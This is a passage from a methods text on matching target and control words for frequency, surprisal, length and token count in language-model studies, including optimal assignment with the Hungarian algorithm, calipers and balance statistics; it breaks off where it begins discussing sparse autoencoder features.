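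None of this shows why people rate rare words as more novel. Writers may choose rare words for fresh metaphors, or raters may mistake an unfamiliar word for an unfamiliar metaphor. "Prying eyes" is a stock phrase, so its high score looks like such a mistake, but the common word "sort" scored almost as high in "sort madame out". Momen and Zarrieß call for ratings based on a clearer theory of novelty.

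### What each kind of matching holds constant

A word's surprisal in context depends on how common the word is and on how well it fits that context. Hopton and colleagues measure fit by pointwise mutual information. If *u* is minus the logarithm of the word's corpus share and *s* is its surprisal in context, then

fit = u − s

When a target and a control have the same *s*, the difference between their *u* values equals the difference in fit. Matching on surprisal therefore produces equally common words only if they fit their contexts equally well. The fit is 11.7 bits for "salt" and 4.3 bits for "with", so their *u* values differ by 7.4 bits.

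Matching on surprisal could introduce a frequency confound in a study of emotion nouns. Suppose "grief" has a surprisal of 3 bits after "At the funeral she was overcome with", and that this context raises its log-probability by 13 bits. A control noun whose context raises its log-probability by only 8 bits would have to be 32 times more common than "grief" (a difference of 5 bits) to have the same surprisal. If emotion nouns generally fit their sentences better than the controls do, matching on surprisal will select controls that are systematically more common than the emotion nouns.

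The researcher could avoid this by also choosing controls that are equally likely in their contexts, but "grief" is likely after "funeral" because of what it means, so matching on likelihood could remove part of what the study is meant to measure. The problem is worse for metaphors, since being unexpected in context is arguably part of what makes a metaphor novel.

Matching on surprisal also leaves most of the variation in frequency in place. In the largest Pythia, the correlation between surprisal and training-text frequency is 0.44. If the relationship is roughly linear, words with identical surprisal would still have about 90% of the original spread in log frequency, because √(1 − 0.44²) is 0.90. At step 128 of the smallest model, they would have only about 30%.

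In-context probability can still be worth controlling. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) compared word frequency with surprisal, the negative log of in-context probability, in Spanish. How often adults said a noun to children predicted when children learned it, with a correlation of −0.59, and none of six surprisal measures reliably improved the prediction. But 45 adults reading short passages looked longer at words with high surprisal, even after Portillo López accounted for frequency and length. A study that compares a model's vectors for words in sentences can match the words on corpus log-probability, then report results with and without surprisal as a separate predictor. Both quantities also matter in grammar tests, where a rare word lowers the likelihood of a whole sentence.

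### Where to count

Counts from the model's own training text are the best choice for matching, because that text shaped its vectors. Michaelov and colleagues obtained such counts with infini-gram, a tool that counts how often any sequence of words occurs in a large corpus. This approach requires a published training corpus, such as Pythia's; otherwise, researchers must use a proxy.

In the metaphor study, the choice of frequency source made little difference. Wordfreq followed the human ratings slightly better, and the training-text counts followed the models' surprisal slightly better. Even counts from the first two million tokens predicted novelty about as well as counts from all 300 billion (both 0.63). Momen and Zarrieß infer that a small corpus is enough for their task.

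That conclusion does not carry over to pairing individual words. A word with a Zipf value of 3 should occur about twice in two million words, but by chance it may occur five times or not at all. Such sampling errors hardly affect a ranking of 15,155 words whose frequencies differ by factors of thousands, but they could easily result in a target being paired with a control that is several times more common.

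Wordfreq's largest lists contain words that occur at least once per 100 million words, according to an older version of its documentation on PyPI, the Python package index. Any other word gets a frequency of zero by default and therefore has no log-probability. Spelling also affects the frequency. In English, "cafe" has a frequency of 12.9 per million words, while "café" has 3.4.

The library's data also stop at 2021. *Why wordfreq will not be updated* explains that text generated by language models has since distorted word counts on the web, and gives the example of "delve", which ChatGPT uses unusually often. wordfreq may therefore underestimate how often such words occur in the training data of models trained on recent web pages.

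### Words with few or no occurrences

The add-one smoothing that van Heuven and colleagues use for the Zipf scale corresponds to this log-probability:

log[(c + 1) / (N + V)]

Here *c* is the word's count, *N* is the size of the corpus and *V* is the number of distinct words or tokens. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to build a control group of sentences. To test whether 60,000 training sentences had helped a model learn a rule of grammar, they compared the effect of removing those sentences with the effect of removing random ones. The random sentences had the same lengths and similar average log-probabilities per word. The two groups' averages differed by about 0.02 standard deviations.

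In a corpus of 100 million words with 50,000 distinct ones, a word that never occurs gets a probability of 1/100,050,000, a base-10 log-probability of −8.0 and a Zipf value of 1.0. A word that occurs once gets a Zipf value of 1.3.

All unseen words in a corpus share the same frequency value. One might have a true rate of once per 200 million words and another once per 10 billion, but they would appear perfectly matched. Excluding unseen words avoids this but removes the rarest targets. Portillo López excluded 24 of 249 nouns because they never occurred in 135,583 words of speech to children. In a corpus that small, a single occurrence corresponds to a Zipf value of 3.9.

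Low counts also bias estimates of log-probability. Hopton and colleagues prove that if an estimate of a word's probability is right on average but noisy, the surprisal calculated from it is too high on average. For example, if a word is equally likely to appear once or three times in the sample, its expected count is 2, but the average base-10 logarithm of the count is 0.24, while the logarithm of 2 is 0.30. Without smoothing, rare words therefore tend to look rarer than they are. A larger corpus reduces this error.

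### Words made of several tokens

Researchers compute the in-context log-probability of a multi-token word by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so surprisal depends on how the tokenizer splits words. In the metaphor data, the smallest Pythia's surprisal ranked a novel metaphor above a conventional one 80% of the time after one training step, when the model had learned practically nothing. This is probably because an untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so a two-token word has about twice the surprisal of a one-token word. Novel metaphors tend to be rare words, which tokenizers split more often. This is another reason to compare the token counts of targets and controls.

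Spaces cause another problem. In GPT-2, Pythia and many other models, a token includes the space before a word but not the space after it. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, illustrate this with "She saw the mark". The probability of the token " mark" also covers "marker", "marked" and "marking", because the model has not yet committed to ending the word. Their correction is

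p(word) = p(its tokens) × p(a new word starts after it) / p(a new word starts before it)

where the end of the text also counts as the start of a new word. Suppose the token " mark" has a probability of 0.02, a new word was certain to start after "the", and there is a 60% chance that another new word starts after "mark". The corrected probability is 0.012, which raises the surprisal by 0.74 bits. The correction is largest for words that are also the beginnings of longer words, so it can affect targets and controls differently.

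Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly but consistently improved predictions of reading times and left the conclusions of earlier studies unchanged. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) reports poorer predictions after a similar correction. The case for the correction doesn't depend on how well surprisal fits human behavior, because without the correction the probabilities of all possible next words can add up to more than 1. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) argues for the more general solution of converting token probabilities into probabilities of character strings before calculating surprisal. Such details can change results. Portillo López had to recompute every analysis after finding errors in the first version of the Spanish study, the most important of them in tokenization, and one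 conclusion changed.

Models that fill in hidden words, such as BERT, need a different correction. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that the usual method, which hides one token at a time, greatly overestimates the probability of words that are split into several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and it can easily predict "so" when "uven" and "ir" are visible. Hiding the later tokens of the word as well solves most of the problem and makes BERT's word scores correlate much more strongly with word frequency.

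Word boundaries also matter when counting words in a corpus. If a tokenizer splits " good" into " go" and "od", a search for those two tokens also finds "goodness". Hopton and colleagues count a match only if the next token starts with a space or the text ends. Michaelov and colleagues avoid the problem by using only words that are single tokens in every model they test, but this excludes many rare words.

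### Inflected forms and lemmas

A lemma groups all the forms of a word, so "grief" and "griefs" count as one. Portillo López counted exact forms, which is usually better for matching because a model has separate tokens for different forms. If a noun's singular occurs 90 times per million words and its plural 10 times, the lemma has a Zipf value of 5 and the plural has a value of 4. Using the lemma's frequency for the plural would make the plural look ten times as common as it is.

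Exact counts carry the opposite risk. A model may represent a rare plural well because it has seen the singular so often, and a control whose singular is just as rare would lack that advantage. Researchers can reduce both risks by choosing controls with the same inflection as the targets and comparing lemma frequencies as a check. Neither kind of count separates a word's meanings. The frequency of "sort" includes every kind of sorting, so it can't show how rare a particular metaphorical use is.

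### Estimating frequency from the model itself

When no suitable counts exist, a researcher can measure how probable a model finds each word in a sentence that gives no hint about it. Kauf and Ivanova put each word after "My word is", and also tried a longer sentence in which the speaker opens a dictionary and picks a word at random. Neutral carrier sentences like these are easy to use and work for any word, but the resulting probability still depends on the context. Words that people would plausibly give as "their word" are more probable after "My word is", and the sentence may suit some parts of speech better than others.

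A less neutral sentence gives a worse estimate of frequency. Portillo López put 225 nouns into the Spanish equivalent of "Mom picked up the ___". The nouns' surprisal in this sentence correlated with their frequency in speech to children at only −0.28 to −0.38, depending on the model, and the three models' surprisals correlated with each other at only about 0.5. The small size of the corpus of speech to children may explain part of the mismatch, but the verb also makes nouns for things a person can pick up more likely. Controls matched to targets on surprisal in this sentence could therefore differ from them in frequency if one set names things that are easier to lift.

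Hopton and colleagues avoid carrier sentences by having the model generate text and counting words in it. Simple counting misses many words. For example, ten million samples from mGPT contained fewer than half of the Finnish words the researchers needed. Their improved method adds up the probability that the model gave the word at each position, whether or not the word appeared. With 500 samples, this made the estimates about 13 times less variable. The improved method took 86 seconds per single-token word on a high-end chip, compared with 4 seconds for simple counting.

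The estimates depend on how representative the generated text is. Samples from mGPT were skewed toward Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which probably explains why "with" came out 64 times rarer than in wordfreq. Chat models distort the estimates further because their later training shifts their probabilities away from the frequencies in the original text. A base model trained mainly on the language under study is a better choice for either method. The researcher can also test the estimates on words with known counts, including some from both the target and control categories, before using them to match words without counts.

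## Neologism studies and the building of a control set by optimal assignment

Some of the most explicit rules for choosing control words come from linguists who study neologisms, or new words. In *Where New Words Are Born*, Ryskina, Rabinovich and colleagues (2020) tested whether new words appear in sparse regions of a word-vector space, where few existing words have similar vectors, and whether they appear in regions whose existing words are becoming more popular. Their targets were 1,000 nouns, including "email", "sitcom" and "sushi", that were more than 20 times as common in American texts from 1990 to 2012 as in texts from 1800 to 1989.

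The team measured how sparse a region is by counting the existing words whose vectors had a cosine above some threshold with the neologism's vector. These counts depend on frequency, because equally common words tend to have similar vectors and can form dense clusters. The team therefore looked for an established noun to pair with each neologism. The control's frequency in the older texts had to be within 25% of the neologism's frequency in the newer ones, and their lengths could differ by at most two characters. The control's frequency also had to show no clear trend between the 1810s and the 1980s, to keep new words out of the control set.

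In *Quantifying Cognitive Factors in Lexical Decline*, Francis, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021) studied words that fell out of use between 1800 and 2010. They paired "solicitude", for example, with "marriages", which was about as common in 1800 and stayed in use. Randomly sampled stable words, by contrast, were two to three times as common at the start as the words that later declined.

*From sunblock to softblock* (Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2020 study, compared new words in published writing with new words in 260 million tweets. It also required each control word to resemble its neologism in meaning.

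| Study | Frequency | Length | Other conditions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryskina and colleagues, 2020 | Within 25% | Within 2 characters | Control's frequency stable over 18 decades | 720 from 1,000 neologisms |
| Francis and colleagues, 2021 | Within 10% | Within 2 characters | Same part of speech, control's frequency stable over 21 decades | 300 in English, 300 in French, 250 in German |
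| Ryskina and colleagues, 2026 | Frequency ranks within 1 percentage point | Within 3 characters | Cosine of at least 0.4 between the two vectors | 231 from 459 Twitter neologisms, 557 from 746 in published writing |

The rank condition in the 2026 study is looser for common words than for rare ones. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, one percentage point is 1,000 ranks. If a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, the words at ranks 50,000 and 51,000 differ in frequency by 2%, but those at ranks 1,000 and 2,000 differ twofold. A limit on the difference in log-probability allows the same frequency ratio at every rank.

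Francis and colleagues compared declining and stable words in frequency-matched pairs. They rejected the simpler approach of choosing two lists that cover the same range of frequencies because frequency also affects the properties they wanted to compare. Common words have more meanings, for example, so variation in the number of meanings across a wide frequency range could hide a difference between declining and stable words of the same frequency. Comparing words within pairs removes most of that variation. In their English pairs, the declining words averaged 3.9 meanings in 1800 and the stable words averaged 5.3.

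### More pairs or closer pairs

Ryskina and colleagues (2026) formed the pairs with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which finds as many acceptable pairs as possible without using any word twice. This problem is called maximum bipartite matching. Suppose "sitcom" can be paired with "cinema" or "comedy", but "camcorder" only with "cinema". Pairing "sitcom" with "cinema" first would leave "camcorder" without a control. Hopcroft–Karp searches for chains of swaps that free up a partner, so it would move "sitcom" to "comedy" and pair "camcorder" with "cinema". It stops when no such chain can add another pair.

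No other pairing under the same conditions could therefore have matched more than 231 of the 459 Twitter words. The conditions left the other 228 without a control, and Ryskina and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them may affect the findings. The excluded share was smaller in published writing, where 75% of the neologisms were matched.

Maximum matching treats all acceptable pairs as equally good. If the limit on frequency difference is 25%, a control word that is 24% more common than its target counts the same as one with exactly the target's frequency. Optimal assignment finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

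### The assignment problem

The researcher starts with a cost matrix, a table with one row for each target and one column for each candidate control. When frequency is the only concern, the cost of pairing target *i* with candidate *j* is the gap between their log-probabilities, either absolute or squared:

Cᵢⱼ = |tᵢ − cⱼ| or Cᵢⱼ = (tᵢ − cⱼ)²

Let Xᵢⱼ be 1 if target *i* goes with candidate *j* and 0 otherwise. The task is to minimize

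Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ

while every target gets exactly one candidate (Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ = 1 for each *i*) and no candidate serves two targets (Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each *j*).

For example, take two targets with base-10 log-probabilities of −4.0 and −5.0, and two candidates at −4.6 and −3.0. The absolute gaps are:

| | Candidate A (−4.6) | Candidate B (−3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 (−4.0) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Target 2 (−5.0) | 0.4 | 2.0 |

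Optimal assignment finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Going down the list and giving each target its nearest unused candidate can miss that pairing. Here, target 1 would take A, at a distance of 0.6, leaving target 2 with B, at a distance of 2.0, for a total of 2.6. Giving B to target 1 and A to target 2 lowers the total to 1.4, because target 2's match improves by more than target 1's worsens.

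Methods like this, which make the best available choice at each step and never revise it, are called greedy. A greedy program could instead start with the closest pair in the whole table, target 2 and candidate A, and it would find the optimum here. But if candidate B were at −6.0 instead of −3.0, the same program would reach a total of 2.4, although 1.6 is possible.

Both pairings in the table use the same two candidates, so they produce the same control set. The controls' average log-probability is −3.8, and the targets' is −4.5. A probe or an RSA test that treats the controls as one group would give the same result with either pairing. For such tests, optimal assignment helps only if there are more candidates than targets or if the researcher drops poorly matched pairs.

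When the pool has more candidates than are needed, the pairing also determines which ones become controls. If words at −4.1 and −5.2 were added to the pool, the optimal pairing would use those two instead of A and B, with a total gap of 0.3 and a control-set average of −4.65. A large pool improves the match more than any refinement of the algorithm does.

### The Hungarian algorithm

Checking every possible pairing is impractical, because two sets of 200 words allow about 10³⁷⁵ one-to-one pairings. Harold Kuhn published a fast method for finding the best one in 1955. He named it the Hungarian method because it built on earlier work by the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry.

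Subtracting the same number from every entry in a row doesn't change which pairing is best. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from that row, so all the totals fall by the same amount. The same is true of columns when the two sets are the same size. The algorithm uses these subtractions to create zeros while keeping every entry at zero or above. If it can then form a complete pairing from zeros alone, that pairing must be optimal, because no total can be negative.

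In the example, the smallest entry is 0.6 in the first row and 0.4 in the second. Subtracting each from its own row leaves (0, 0.4) and (0, 1.6). Both zeros are in column A, so a one-to-one pairing can't use both. Subtracting 0.4 from column B leaves (0, 0) and (0, 1.2). Target 1 can now go with B and target 2 with A, both at zero. The amounts subtracted, 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4, add up to 1.4, which is the optimal pairing's total in the original table.

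Larger tables usually need more steps. When the zeros still conflict, the algorithm crosses out the fewest rows and columns that together contain every zero. It then subtracts the smallest remaining number from every entry not crossed out and adds it to every entry crossed out twice. This creates a new zero, and the search resumes.

The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of words, so doubling the number of words makes it take about eight times as long. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2018), which uses the algorithm to pair words with their translations, notes this cubic growth. With *n* targets and a larger pool of *m* candidates, a version of the algorithm needs only about *n*²*m* steps. For 200 targets and 10,000 candidates, that is 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

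Researchers rarely need to program this themselves. SciPy, a free Python library, has a function called *linear_sum_assignment* that takes a cost matrix and returns the optimal pairs, using a related method, a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm. The matrix can have more columns (candidates) than rows (targets), in which case every target gets a control and the remaining candidates go unused.

### When sorting is enough

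If frequency is the only property to match and the two sets are the same size, the researcher does not need a solver. They can sort both lists by log-probability and pair targets with controls in order, starting with the rarest of each.

*Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) gives a short proof. Take two targets with log-probabilities *a* ≤ *b* and two controls with *c* ≤ *d*. For any convex function *h*, such as the absolute value or the square,

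h(a − c) + h(b − d) ≤ h(a − d) + h(b − c)

The left side pairs the words in order, which gives 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 in the example, and the right side crosses them, which gives 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6. Uncrossing two pairs therefore never increases the total. Any pairing that isn't in sorted order contains a crossing, and removing the crossings one at a time produces the sorted pairing, so no other pairing has a lower total.

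According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), sorting takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, far fewer than *n*³. The sorted pairing is the only optimum for squared gaps, but absolute gaps can produce ties. For targets at −5.0 and −4.0 and controls at −3.0 and −2.0, the sorted pairing has gaps of 2 and 2, and the crossed pairing has gaps of 3 and 1. Both pairings have a total gap of 4, but the squared gaps add up to 8 for the sorted pairing and 10 for the crossed one. Minimizing squared gaps is therefore better for avoiding a few very bad pairs, because minimizing absolute gaps allows one bad pair if enough others improve.

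Sorting works because log-probabilities lie on a single line. With spare candidates, the best pairs still follow the sorted order, but sorting doesn't determine which candidates to leave out. When the words must also match on a second property, there may be no order that suits both. Suppose the targets are a one-token word at −4.0 and a two-token word at −4.2, and the controls are a two-token word at −4.0 and a one-token word at −4.2. Sorting by frequency matches frequency exactly but mismatches the token count in both pairs. Swapping the controls matches the token counts but leaves a log-probability gap of 0.2 in each pair. Which pairing is better depends on how much a difference of one token matters relative to a difference in frequency, and the researcher has to set that weighting in the cost function.

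### Several properties in one cost

A common way to combine properties is a weighted sum:

Cᵢⱼ = w₁ · |difference in log-probability| / s₁ + w₂ · |difference in length| / s₂ + w₃ · |difference in tokens| / s₃

Here each *s* is the standard deviation of that property, so the result doesn't depend on the units, and each *w* is a weight the researcher chooses to set the trade-off between properties. If log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and length has a standard deviation of two letters and a weight of 0.5, a mismatch of one letter adds 0.25 to the total, as does a gap of 0.2 in log-probability. The solver will therefore accept a control up to 1.6 times more common than another if its length is one letter closer to the target's.

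No formula gives the right weights. If frequency is the main confound, it should have the largest weight, and the researcher should choose the other weights before seeing any results. Most studies of language models should also match on token count. Ryskina and colleagues matched the Twitter words on length in characters, but when they used vectors from RoBERTa, the model's tokenizer split many unusual spellings into odd pieces. The nearest neighbors of "smol" were words that share its opening letters, such as "smthin" and "smtimes", rather than words with a similar meaning, such as "cute".

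Other properties, such as part of speech, are better as strict requirements. To stop the solver from pairing a noun with a verb, the researcher gives that pair an infinite cost, or one larger than any possible total of the ordinary costs. If every property except frequency is a strict requirement, the researcher can again use sorting. The words are divided into cells, such as two-token nouns, and in any cell with equal numbers of targets and controls, the researcher sorts both by frequency and pairs them in order.

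### Calipers and unmatched targets

A caliper is the largest mismatch the researcher will accept within a pair. In the example, a caliper of 0.5 leaves only the pair of target 2 and candidate A, which differ by 0.4. Target 1 drops out because it is 0.6 from A and 1.0 from B. A gap of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale still means that one word is about 3.2 times as common as the other. The frequency limits in the older neologism study and the study of declining words work like much narrower calipers. A limit of 25% corresponds to a gap of about 0.1, and a limit of 10% to about 0.04.

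The caliper should apply before the solver runs. Suppose the targets have log-probabilities of −5.0, −4.0 and −3.0, and the candidates have log-probabilities of −4.0, −3.0 and −1.0. With squared costs, the optimal assignment pairs them in sorted order, with gaps of 1, 1 and 2. A caliper of 0.5 applied afterwards would reject all three pairs, although two of the targets have candidates with exactly their log-probability. If the researcher forbids pairs outside the caliper from the start, the solver can find those two matches.

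When some pairs are forbidden, a target may have no permitted partner, but the solver needs a complete assignment. Adding a dummy column for each target, meaning "no control", allows the target to go unmatched. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* pads its matrix in a similar way so that some words can go without a translation.

The penalty for assigning a target to a dummy determines how readily the solver drops targets. Suppose the caliper is 0.5. Target 1 is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B, while target 2 is 0.40 from A and too far from B. Keeping both targets gives a total of 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. If the dummy penalty is 0.5, the solver drops target 2 and pairs target 1 with A, for a total of 0.30 + 0.5 = 0.80. If the penalty is 100, it keeps both. A very high penalty makes the solver find as many pairs as possible, as Hopcroft–Karp does,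 and then choose the pairing of that size with the smallest total distance.

Dropping targets changes which words the results apply to. If a caliper removes mainly the most common emotion nouns, the results apply only to the less common ones. Researchers should therefore list the dropped words and compare their frequencies with those of the remaining words. They also need to judge whether the remaining pairs are close enough, since the solver doesn't determine this.

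### Matching programs from psychology

Psychologists have written several programs for choosing matched lists of words. Boland, Bunder and Heathcote (2013) compare two of the best known in *Picking Items for Experimental Sets*. One of them, Match, from 2007, builds sets of similar words, one from each list, adds up the distances within the sets, and then backtracks to look for a better combination. It can find the optimum, but only by searching an enormous tree of possibilities, which takes an extremely long time. With two lists, its goal is essentially an assignment problem, which modern solvers finish quickly, but the problem is much harder with three or more.

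The other program, SOS (2012), starts with a random selection and swaps words to improve it. It uses simulated annealing, which accepts some swaps that worsen the selection early on to avoid settling on a poor one. SOS is more flexible than an assignment solver. It can match pairs or whole groups, fit a list to a given distribution, or make two lists as different as possible in one property while matching them in others. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best selection. Liben-Nowell and colleagues also describe BALI, which uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best solutions.

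Groups of words matched by their averages can still be very different. Boland and colleagues give the example of two lists of 15 words that both average three letters. One has three words of each length from one to five letters, and the other has only three-letter words. Their earlier program compared the number of words at each length, but it treated a one-letter difference the same as a four-letter one. Their 2013 version compares cumulative counts, meaning the number of words with up to one letter, up to two letters, and so on, so larger differences count for more.

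For two lists and one evenly spaced property, the total difference in cumulative counts equals the total absolute gap in the sorted pairing (both are 18 for the lists above). Pairing words closely on a single property and giving the two lists similar distributions are therefore the same task. The cumulative method was slow on the harder problems in the team's tests, which involved up to ten lists and many properties. Its best version proved a solution optimal within two hours in 37% of the tests, compared with 73% for the older method.

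Group matching makes whole groups similar without pairing individual words. Kiss, Gorman and van Santen (2021), in *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items*, present ldamatch, an R package that removes words until the groups no longer differ clearly on statistical tests. They tried it on 3,727 English verbs, 134 of them irregular. Irregular verbs such as "think" and "leave" are on average much more common than regular ones. To match the groups on frequency, the program removed 49 irregular and 1,060 regular verbs, which left 85 and 2,533. One-to-one pairing could have kept at most 134 of each.

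Keeping more words gives later tests more power, but the search is slow. The program took 18 hours on this problem. Rechecking the groups only after every 100 removals cut that to 17 minutes and lost just one more irregular verb and 22 more regular ones. A program that removes one word at a time can also get stuck. If each end of the frequency range has an extreme word, removing either one alone makes the averages less equal, although removing both would help. Some of the team's methods therefore look several removals ahead.

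Kiss and colleagues describe their problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that choosing two lists with nearly equal averages on several properties is also NP-hard. Optimal assignment is much easier because it minimizes a sum over separate pairs. Matching averages may be enough if the outcome depends linearly on frequency, and Kiss and colleagues cite a 1973 analysis by the statistician Donald Rubin for this. But if the relationship is curved, as it is for word recognition speed, groups with equal average frequency can still have different outcomes because of frequency.

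Pairs also help when the researcher trains a probe. If both members of each pair go into the same set, training or test, the targets and controls in each set have similar frequencies.

### Choosing candidates that lack the target meaning

Optimal assignment cannot correct for a pool of unsuitable words. In the 2026 neologism study, each control had to resemble its neologism, which produced pairs such as "e-mail" and "message", and "cringiest" and "silliest". This suits a study of newness, because the paired words share a topic but differ in age. In a study of emotion, the same requirement would pair "joy" with words like "delight", leaving little difference in emotion for a probe to detect.

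Even in the neologism study, some controls may be neologisms. Two of the published Twitter examples, "un-followed" and "staycation", look like recent coinages. The 2020 study excluded such words by requiring controls to have a stable frequency, but its successor had no such requirement. If many controls were like these, the comparison would understate how much new words differ from old ones.

For the emotion example, the researcher could start with all nouns in a dictionary and remove any that human raters associate with emotion or that appear on an existing list of emotion-related words. The researcher needs to write down a rule in advance for borderline words such as "funeral" and "tears". Keeping these words makes the probe's task harder than removing them.

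The researcher should not use the studied model's vectors to decide which candidates are too similar to the targets. Removing nouns whose vectors are close to those of the emotion nouns would make the two groups easier to separate, whatever the vectors represent. Keeping only one form of each word, as Francis and colleagues did for their declining words, is also sensible. Otherwise, "muffin" might appear in the probe's training set and "muffins" in its test set.

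### Drawing several control sets

An assignment solver usually returns the same control set every time, so a single run can't show how much the result depends on those particular words. Researchers can get different sets by giving the solver a random half of the pool in each run. Liben-Nowell and colleagues instead gave every word a random weight, had a solver find the two matched lists with the lowest total weight, and repeated this with new weights.

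In their study of spoken-word recognition, they did so 5,000 times for each of three word properties. Frequency and the number of similar-sounding words both clearly mattered in the full set of words, but frequency had a statistically significant effect in only 73% of runs and the number of similar-sounding words in only 54%. The third property, how often a word's similar-sounding neighbors also resemble each other, had no apparent effect in the full set but was still significant in 105 runs, 64 in one direction and 41 in the other.

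In 2020, Ryskina and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with five random control sets, matched for frequency and length but not for stability. The number of neighbors distinguished new words from controls in all five sets with medium-sized neighborhoods, but failed to in several sets with the smallest and largest neighborhoods. For each category of words in their study, He and colleagues draw 20 matched random sets, relaxing the match where no suitable token exists.

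A larger pool of candidates can supply more distinct control sets. If 300 candidates are suitable for 200 targets, two random control sets of 200 will share about 133 words, so agreement between their results means little. With 10,000 suitable candidates, the two sets will share about four. Controls for very common targets are the hardest to vary because few words match them, so the same controls appear in every set.

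Repeated draws from the same pool also can't show how the rule that defines the pool affects the result. In the 2020 study, a regression on the largest neighborhoods accounted for how fast the neighbors were growing in popularity. New words were associated with denser regions when the controls were stable words, but with sparser regions when the controls were not restricted to stable words. Both results were statistically significant. A researcher who is unsure about a condition such as stability should therefore draw several control sets with it and several without it.

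## Sparse autoencoder features and how close a match must be

An assignment solver finds the closest pairing that the candidate pool allows, but this pairing may still be poor. No value of the correlation between the targets' log-probabilities and those of their controls shows that a match is adequate, and there is no agreed cutoff. The studies of neologisms and declining words instead limit the gap within each pair.

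### Why correlation can't settle it

Suppose four targets have base-10 log-probabilities of −4, −5, −6 and −7, and their controls have −5, −6, −7 and −8. The correlation is 1, although every control is ten times rarer than its target. Correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together, so adding the same amount to every value in one list doesn't change the correlation.

The standardized mean difference does reflect the shift. It is the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Here the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1.29, which gives 0.77. Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, also falls when one list is shifted. For targets *t* and controls *c* it is

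2 × covariance(t, c) / [variance(t) + variance(c) + (mean of t − mean of c)²]

and it reaches 1 only if every control has exactly its target's value. In the example it is 2 × 1.25 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 1) = 0.71.

Sorting two word lists by frequency and pairing them in order inflates the correlation, because no other pairing of the same words gives a higher one. Suppose a researcher paired the 200 emotion nouns and 200 random nouns from the opening example this way. If both lists follow bell curves, the correlation would be about 0.99, even though the emotion nouns are on average ten times more common.

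A low correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose words are paired by length, and targets with log10 frequencies of −5.0, −5.1, −5.2 and −5.3 get controls at −5.1, −5.0, −5.3 and −5.2. The correlation is only 0.6, although no pair differs by more than 0.1, or about 26% in frequency. It is low because the words cover a narrow frequency range. With targets at −4, −5, −6 and −7, gaps of the same size give a correlation of 0.997.

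| Targets | Controls | Correlation | Lin's concordance | Standardized mean difference | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −5, −6, −7 | −5, −6, −7, −8 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| −5.0, −5.1, −5.2, −5.3 | −5.1, −5.2, −5.3, −5.4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| −5.0, −5.1, −5.2, −5.3 | −5.1, −5.0, −5.3, −5.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −4, −5, −6, −7 | −4.1, −4.9, −6.1, −6.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1 |

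The top two rows agree on all three statistics, although the controls are ten times rarer in one and only about 20% rarer in the other. Correlation, concordance and the standardized mean difference all depend on how widely the word frequencies are spread, so researchers also need to report the frequency gaps in log units.

### How large a difference matters

Some fields have cutoffs for the standardized mean difference, but these are conventions. *What are the effects of Teach For America*, a review of an American teacher-training program, uses thresholds from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that assesses education research. Under these thresholds, two groups of pupils count as equivalent if their earlier test scores differ by at most 0.05 standard deviations. If the difference is larger, the study has to adjust for the earlier scores. There is a second threshold at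 0.25, although the review accepted adjusted results on both sides of it.

Researchers who study children with developmental conditions also have to decide how closely comparison groups must match. According to *The Perfect Match!*, a review of their methods, Sara Kover and Amy Atwood recommend a standardized mean difference close to 0 and a ratio of variances close to 1, but acknowledge that nobody knows the exact thresholds.

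For a probe, a researcher can work out how much harm a given difference could do. If log frequency follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the best single cutoff on frequency labels this share of the words correctly:

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

Here *d* is the standardized mean difference and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula gives 51% for a difference of 0.05, 55% for 0.25 and 65% for 0.77. A difference of 0.25 could explain nearly all the success of a probe that labels 56% of words correctly, but it can't explain much of the success of one that labels 90% correctly.

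For other measurements, the bias is roughly *d* times the measurement's correlation with log frequency, as in the earlier BERT example. With the correlation of −0.36 used there, a difference of 0.25 would lower the more common group's average cosine by 0.09 standard deviations. This is smaller than the standard error with 200 words per group, so it would be hard to notice. With 10,000 words per group, the standard error is 0.014, and the same bias would look like a highly significant effect. Larger studies need closer matches because adding words reduces the noise but not the bias.

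Targets and controls with the same average log frequency are still poorly matched if their spreads differ. Suppose the standard deviation is twice as large among the targets. A rule that labels very common and very rare words as targets, and everything in between as controls, would be right about 66% of the time. A linear probe that reads frequency from a single direction can't apply this rule, but a more flexible probe can. The variance ratio would reveal the problem, since it is 4 in this example.

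### Matching sparse autoencoder features

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested the same comparison at three levels of closeness. They studied features of sparse autoencoders rather than words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the vectors from one layer of a language model as sums of simpler parts:

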